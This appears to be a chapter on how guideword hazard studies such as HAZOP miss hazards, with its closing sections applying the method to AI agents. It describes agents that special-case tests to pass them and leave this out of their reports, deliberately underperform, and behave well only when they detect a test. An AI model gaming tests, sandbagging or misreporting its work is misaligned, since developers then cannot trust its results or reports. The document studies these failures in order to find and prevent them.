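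## What do guideword studies overlook?

Guideword studies can miss a large share of the hazards in a system, even in industries with decades of practice. When two teams examine the same system, each usually finds hazards that the other missed, and both tend to miss whatever lies outside the boundary they started with. AI agents add further difficulties because their developers may never have stated exactly what they want an agent to do, and an agent may behave differently during testing.

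### Checking a study against later experience

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, tried several kinds of hazard analysis on a unit that a Danish chemical company was building. They wanted an analysis to be complete, meaning it finds a high proportion of the potential sources of risk, and discriminating, meaning a high proportion of what it finds turns out to be real. These aims can conflict because a team can easily list possible threats but needs much more work to confirm that they are real.

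Nobody can directly calculate how complete a hazard analysis is, because that would require a full list of the risks. Taylor and colleagues therefore compared their results with those of other methods, with case histories from similar plants and with experience of running the unit. The HAZOP meetings for the final design took three people two days. Engineers still had to add some safety equipment after commissioning checks, because the initial safety analysis had overlooked the need for it.

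Other researchers have looked back from accidents to see whether an earlier study had predicted them. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) says these reviews commonly find that the study team had identified only half of the important scenarios. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports somewhat better figures from experiments by Suokas. Among hazards of the kind HAZOP looks for, it found 89 per cent of those identified by any method in the experiment. It found 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

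Accident records can make a study look worse than it was, because a hazard that the team finds and the engineers remove causes no accident. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios and the team finds 80 of them. If the resulting safeguards prevent three quarters of those 80, 20 scenarios that the team found and 20 that it overlooked can still happen. Someone who looked only at the accidents would conclude that the team had found half the scenarios.

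Developers of AI agents can't yet compare guideword studies with incident records, because they have few completed studies and few detailed records. But they could compare the results of two teams that study the same agent, as other industries have done.

### Two contractors with the same requirement

Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a vehicle. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One safety auditor matched the two lists halfway through the assessment, and another matched them at the end. The halfway figures below leave out some optional features that the project later dropped.

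| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimated total comes from capture-recapture, a technique that biologists use to count animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. If one team finds *N*₁ hazards, the other finds *N*₂, and *N*₁₂ are on both lists, the estimate is:

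*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

Halfway through, this gives 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, so contractor 1 had found about two thirds of them and contractor 2 about half. By the end, each had found more than 85 per cent. The hazards that only one contractor listed included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, which seem obvious in hindsight. The contractors gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and in two cases one rated the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of these differences had a good explanation, such as one design's use of more toxic materials.

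The final figure may be too low, because the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 60 easy hazards and 40 hard ones, and each team finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each list has 58 hazards, and on average 49 are on both. The estimate is 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69, although the true total is 100.

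This error would probably be larger for AI agents. People who study misalignment have mostly read the same papers about reward hacking and shutdown, so two teams may agree because they remember the same examples. Agreement would be stronger evidence if one team came from outside the field.

### Two workshops at a clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) found much less agreement when it compared two methods in a hospital setting. It studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five staff used the structured what-if technique, a quicker relative of HAZOP that also relies on guidewords and prompts. The facilitators asked questions at each step, such as what would happen if nobody obtained the list of patients. A second group of five, with the same mix of jobs,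 used failure mode analysis, in which staff consider how each step could fail and then rate the likelihood and severity.

Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work. Two researchers then compared the lists.

| | What-if group | Failure mode group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
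| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other treated as a single item. The failure mode group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further analysis. The what-if group had no full match for any of them.

Counting each partial match as half, Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that about 190 risks existed. On the same count, the two groups together found about 110. The estimate is rough because only one small group used each method. The what-if workshop lasted two hours and the failure mode workshop lasted six. The what-if group found more risks per hour, but the failure mode group also had to consider causes and decide which risks needed further analysis. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the time.

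The risks that both groups missed are more informative. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The failure mode group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list.

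Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the diagram, which covered only the steps under the clinic's direct control. The same finding applies to AI agents. A second team given the same six attributes for the shop's agent would also have had no prompt to consider what the agent reads, so it might have missed the hidden instructions that the first grid left out. A team that wants a fair check on its study's boundary should let the second team draw up its own nodes and attributes.

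Guideword studies can also miss problems at the boundaries between nodes. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, recommends examining each boundary twice, once from each side, and considering both what crosses it and what that would cause. Where an agent hands its work to a developer for review, a team could study the agent and ask how an incomplete report could mislead the developer, then study the review and ask how a hurried approval could affect what the agent does next.

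### When a language model runs the study

Much of the cost of a HAZOP study is experienced people's time, but a language model can also fill in a worksheet. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and prompt, then compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared. The cheapest model cost about one US cent per worksheet.

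All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they generated were valid. This is probably because HAZOP worksheets all use the same vocabulary, so a model can reproduce the expected phrases while getting the causes and consequences wrong. The safeguards the models recommended were mostly procedures and varied little. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, so the share of valid scenarios may now be higher. The gap between similarity and validity is still a reason to judge any model's worksheet by its content rather than by its similarity to an expert's.

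Programs without language models had the same difficulty. Researchers at Loughborough University built AutoHAZID, which traced how a fault would spread through a model of the plant. In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues compared it with conventional HAZOP reports and identified four rules of thumb that human teams used and the program lacked. In *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, Pasman and Rogers say that only about 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios from a system built around AutoHAZID were correct and useful.

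Most recent projects keep people involved. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, describes using a language model to identify hazards in a portable system for producing drinking water. The researchers split the task into several prompts, supplied worked examples and asked the model to reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers aimed to support the early stages of hazard identification and were cautious about where the tools can help.

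In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had AI agents draft a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including a HAZOP study, for $224 in model fees. When he planted faults to test the automated checks on the design files, the checks caught only the faults their rules covered. He concludes that a HAZOP study still needs a team. The low cost is not evidence of the design's quality, because no independent engineer had reviewed it.

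Commercial tools have similar weaknesses. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products, only two of which used AI. One of those two tended to produce made-up information and was less accurate when a task differed from the examples it was given. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out two other kinds of hazard analysis without help.

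None of these studies examines an AI agent's goal. A model asked to examine such a goal would have learned about misalignment largely from published work, so it could fill every cell with well-known failures in slightly different words. A team could check for this by also asking the same model to list failures without guidewords. Only failures that appear in the grid but not in that list would be evidence that the guidewords help.

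Combining several analyses might help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports a trial of another method in which individual participants did poorly, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. Pooling ten runs of one language model would probably help less than pooling ten people, since the runs share the same training and may omit the same things.

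### Completeness and "other than"

HAZOP's reputation for thoroughness rests on its guidewords covering every type of deviation. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues accept in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that the method can cover a very high proportion of deviations. But they say its success depends critically on how well the team interprets the guidewords, and that some guidewords have a "catch-all quality which is hard to do justice to".

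The guideword "other than" covers every possible deviation, because an AI agent either does what the developer intended or does something else. A grid with the single cell "other than the intention" would therefore be logically complete, but the team would still have to think of every failure unaided. The other guidewords narrow the search. With "late", for example, the team knows that the agent does the right thing and only has to consider the delay.

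In the shop example, the cell for "other than" applied to the objective has one entry, in which the agent reorganises the repository's folders. The agent might also write an article about the fault, use the shop's computers to mine cryptocurrency or start repairing another company's program. These all belong in the same cell, and the guideword gives no reason to think of one before another. A team that stopped after the first could still mark the cell complete.

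The problem is smaller in a chemical plant. To find what could flow through a pipe other than water, the team can go through the liquids stored on the site and check which could reach the pipe. Taylor and colleagues thought a complete analysis was possible within well-defined limits, for example of operator error, because an operator can interact with a plant in only a limited number of ways. An AI agent that could only press three buttons would be limited in the same way, but one that can write and run its own programs is not.

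A team can still borrow the idea of an inventory. For the shop's agent, it could list the repository, the test program, the deployment login, the settings file and the means of contacting the developer, then ask what the agent could do with each item other than what the developer wants. The answers would not be complete, but a reader could see which items the team had considered. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) asks analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, and the inventory would partly meet that request.

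Duplicates in a grid also have some value here. Rushton and colleagues note that the same scenario often comes up under several guidewords, which gives the team a second chance to notice it. But repetition bores people, and a bored team suggests fewer causes and consequences.

Even a deviation that reaches the worksheet can do little good if the team misunderstands it. Turner divided a typical hazard workshop into 25 steps and looked for ways each could go wrong. Incorrect diagnosis was the most common type of failure on his list, though he did not measure how often each failure occurs in practice. The reversed effects in Molloy and McDermid's braking worksheet are a real example of incorrect diagnosis.

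### Models without a stated intent

The shop's agent had a single task, so the team could write down an intent for it. A general-purpose model may help one person with a contract and another with a poem, so its developer can't describe the right result for every request in advance. Without an intent, a study team has nothing to compare the model's behaviour with.

Some developers partly fill this gap by publishing specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, including when instructions conflict. Suppose a specification says the model should follow the instructions of the company that built an app when a user's request conflicts with them, and the company has told the model not to disclose a customer's address. Under "reverse", the model follows the user and discloses the address. Under "part of", it withholds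 the street but gives the postcode. Under "late", it refuses only after giving the address.

Guidewords work less well on instructions that call for judgement. If a specification asks the model to be helpful without being overbearing, team members may disagree about whether an answer is "less helpful" than intended. They may then skip the instruction, much as the failure mode group at the clinic set aside patients' understanding. The worksheet would cover the precise rules well but omit some of the behaviour that matters most. Recording the skipped instructions would at least show readers what was left out.

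A team can instead study one use of the model at a time, as in the shop example. This makes the intent easier to state, but a wrong goal that affects the model in many settings would appear as a separate deviation in each study, as with the insulin pump in Hawkins and colleagues' guidance.

### Intentions that do harm

A guideword study looks for deviations from the intent, so it misses harm that an agent does by carrying out the intent. Suppose the shop asks an agent to sell more delivery insurance, and the agent adds insurance to every order unless the customer removes it. If the team has written "increase sales of insurance" as the objective, the agent has not deviated from it.

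*Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) describes a similar weakness in ordinary HAZOP. The discussion may be too narrow to catch problems with fundamental assumptions, and the study relies on designers, who can struggle to be objective about their own work.

One remedy is to repeat the study from someone else's point of view, as EHAZOP does when it uses the expectations of a robot's user. A customer's intent might be "buy only what I have chosen". The guideword "as well as" then covers the agent that adds insurance, because it buys the right order plus something extra. This second study takes more time, and the team has to decide how to handle existing conflicts between what the shop wants and what its customers want.

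A team can also start with the harm. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other established tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because computers have spread and people's roles have changed. She developed STPA, the method Mylius applied to an AI company, so she is not a neutral judge. Still, a short list of unacceptable outcomes, such as customers paying for things they did not choose, would be a useful addition to a grid. A team could then identify the insurance problem without having to call it a deviation, provided that somebody had thought to list that outcome.

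### Failures that need several deviations

Elhosary and Moselhi also note that HAZOP concentrates on single events and gives less attention to combinations of them. Many serious failures need more than one thing to go wrong. In the shop example, the agent might pass the tests with a special case for three order values, leave this out of its report and deploy the program. Customers would then pay the wrong price, but only because all three deviations happened. The developer could have rejected the special case if the agent had reported it, or found it during a review if the agent had not deployed the program.

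A team can't examine every combination of deviations. The 21 meaningful cells in the shop example give 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. The team can use the safeguards column to select the combinations that matter, by asking which other deviations would disable each deviation's safeguard. For example, the main safeguard against a special case is a developer who reads the report, so the team should pair that cell with an incomplete report. Pairing it with an agent that uses too much computing time would add little.

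Taylor and colleagues made a similar selection for their distillation unit. Their basic rule was that no single equipment failure or operating error should cause an extreme event such as a release of liquid. When they thought a failure was especially likely, they also applied the rule to some pairs of failures.

Teams studying AI agents probably need to consider pairs of failures more often. Suppose an agent writes a special case in 5 per cent of its sessions and leaves something important out of its report in 5 per cent. The two would occur together in 0.25 per cent of sessions if they were independent, but in 5 per cent, 20 times as often, if the agent always omitted its special cases from the report. Ghosh's results suggest that such links exist, since two Claude models never mentioned their special cases until he asked for a report. Even if this was only habit, it would have disabled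 the safeguard as effectively as deliberate concealment.

### Behaviour that changes with the situation

A cell describes what an agent does wrong but not when. For example, "less" applied to ability gives an agent that does worse work than it could, but the cell doesn't specify whether this happens on every task, only on security repairs, or only when the agent believes that a good result would lead to further training.

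The omission is serious for a system that can recognise a test. If an agent showed no deviation in 1,000 independent sessions, a developer could normally be 95 per cent confident that it deviates in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such sessions. But if the agent behaves well only because it has noticed signs of a test, that figure applies only to sessions with those signs. The rate in other sessions could be anything, and another 1,000 tests of the same kind would not help to estimate it.

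Ordinary systems can also behave differently in different situations. Rushton and colleagues point out that a plant is likely to be more dangerous during start-up, shutdown and maintenance than in normal operation, and they think some HAZOP procedures pay too little attention to this. A careful team studies these modes separately. For an AI agent, the modes could include a test, ordinary use with a person watching, and a long session with nobody watching. The team would go through at least the most serious cells once for each mode.

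A guideword study could also apply the guidewords to the situation, as Zendel and colleagues did when they examined the path of light to a camera. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin looked faultless as long as the coin was at the end of the level. Applying "other than" to the coin's position leads directly to the experiment that exposed the fault, which was to move the coin. Applying it to the agent's goal might have suggested that the agent had learned a different goal, but not how to test for this.

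The team could apply "less" to supervision by giving the shop's agent the same repair twice, once with a message that a developer will read every change and once without. They could apply "no" to signs of a test by giving the agent a task in an obviously artificial repository and then in a copy of a real one. If the agent behaved worse in the second version of either experiment, the team would have found a condition to add to the worksheet. If it behaved equally well in both, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.
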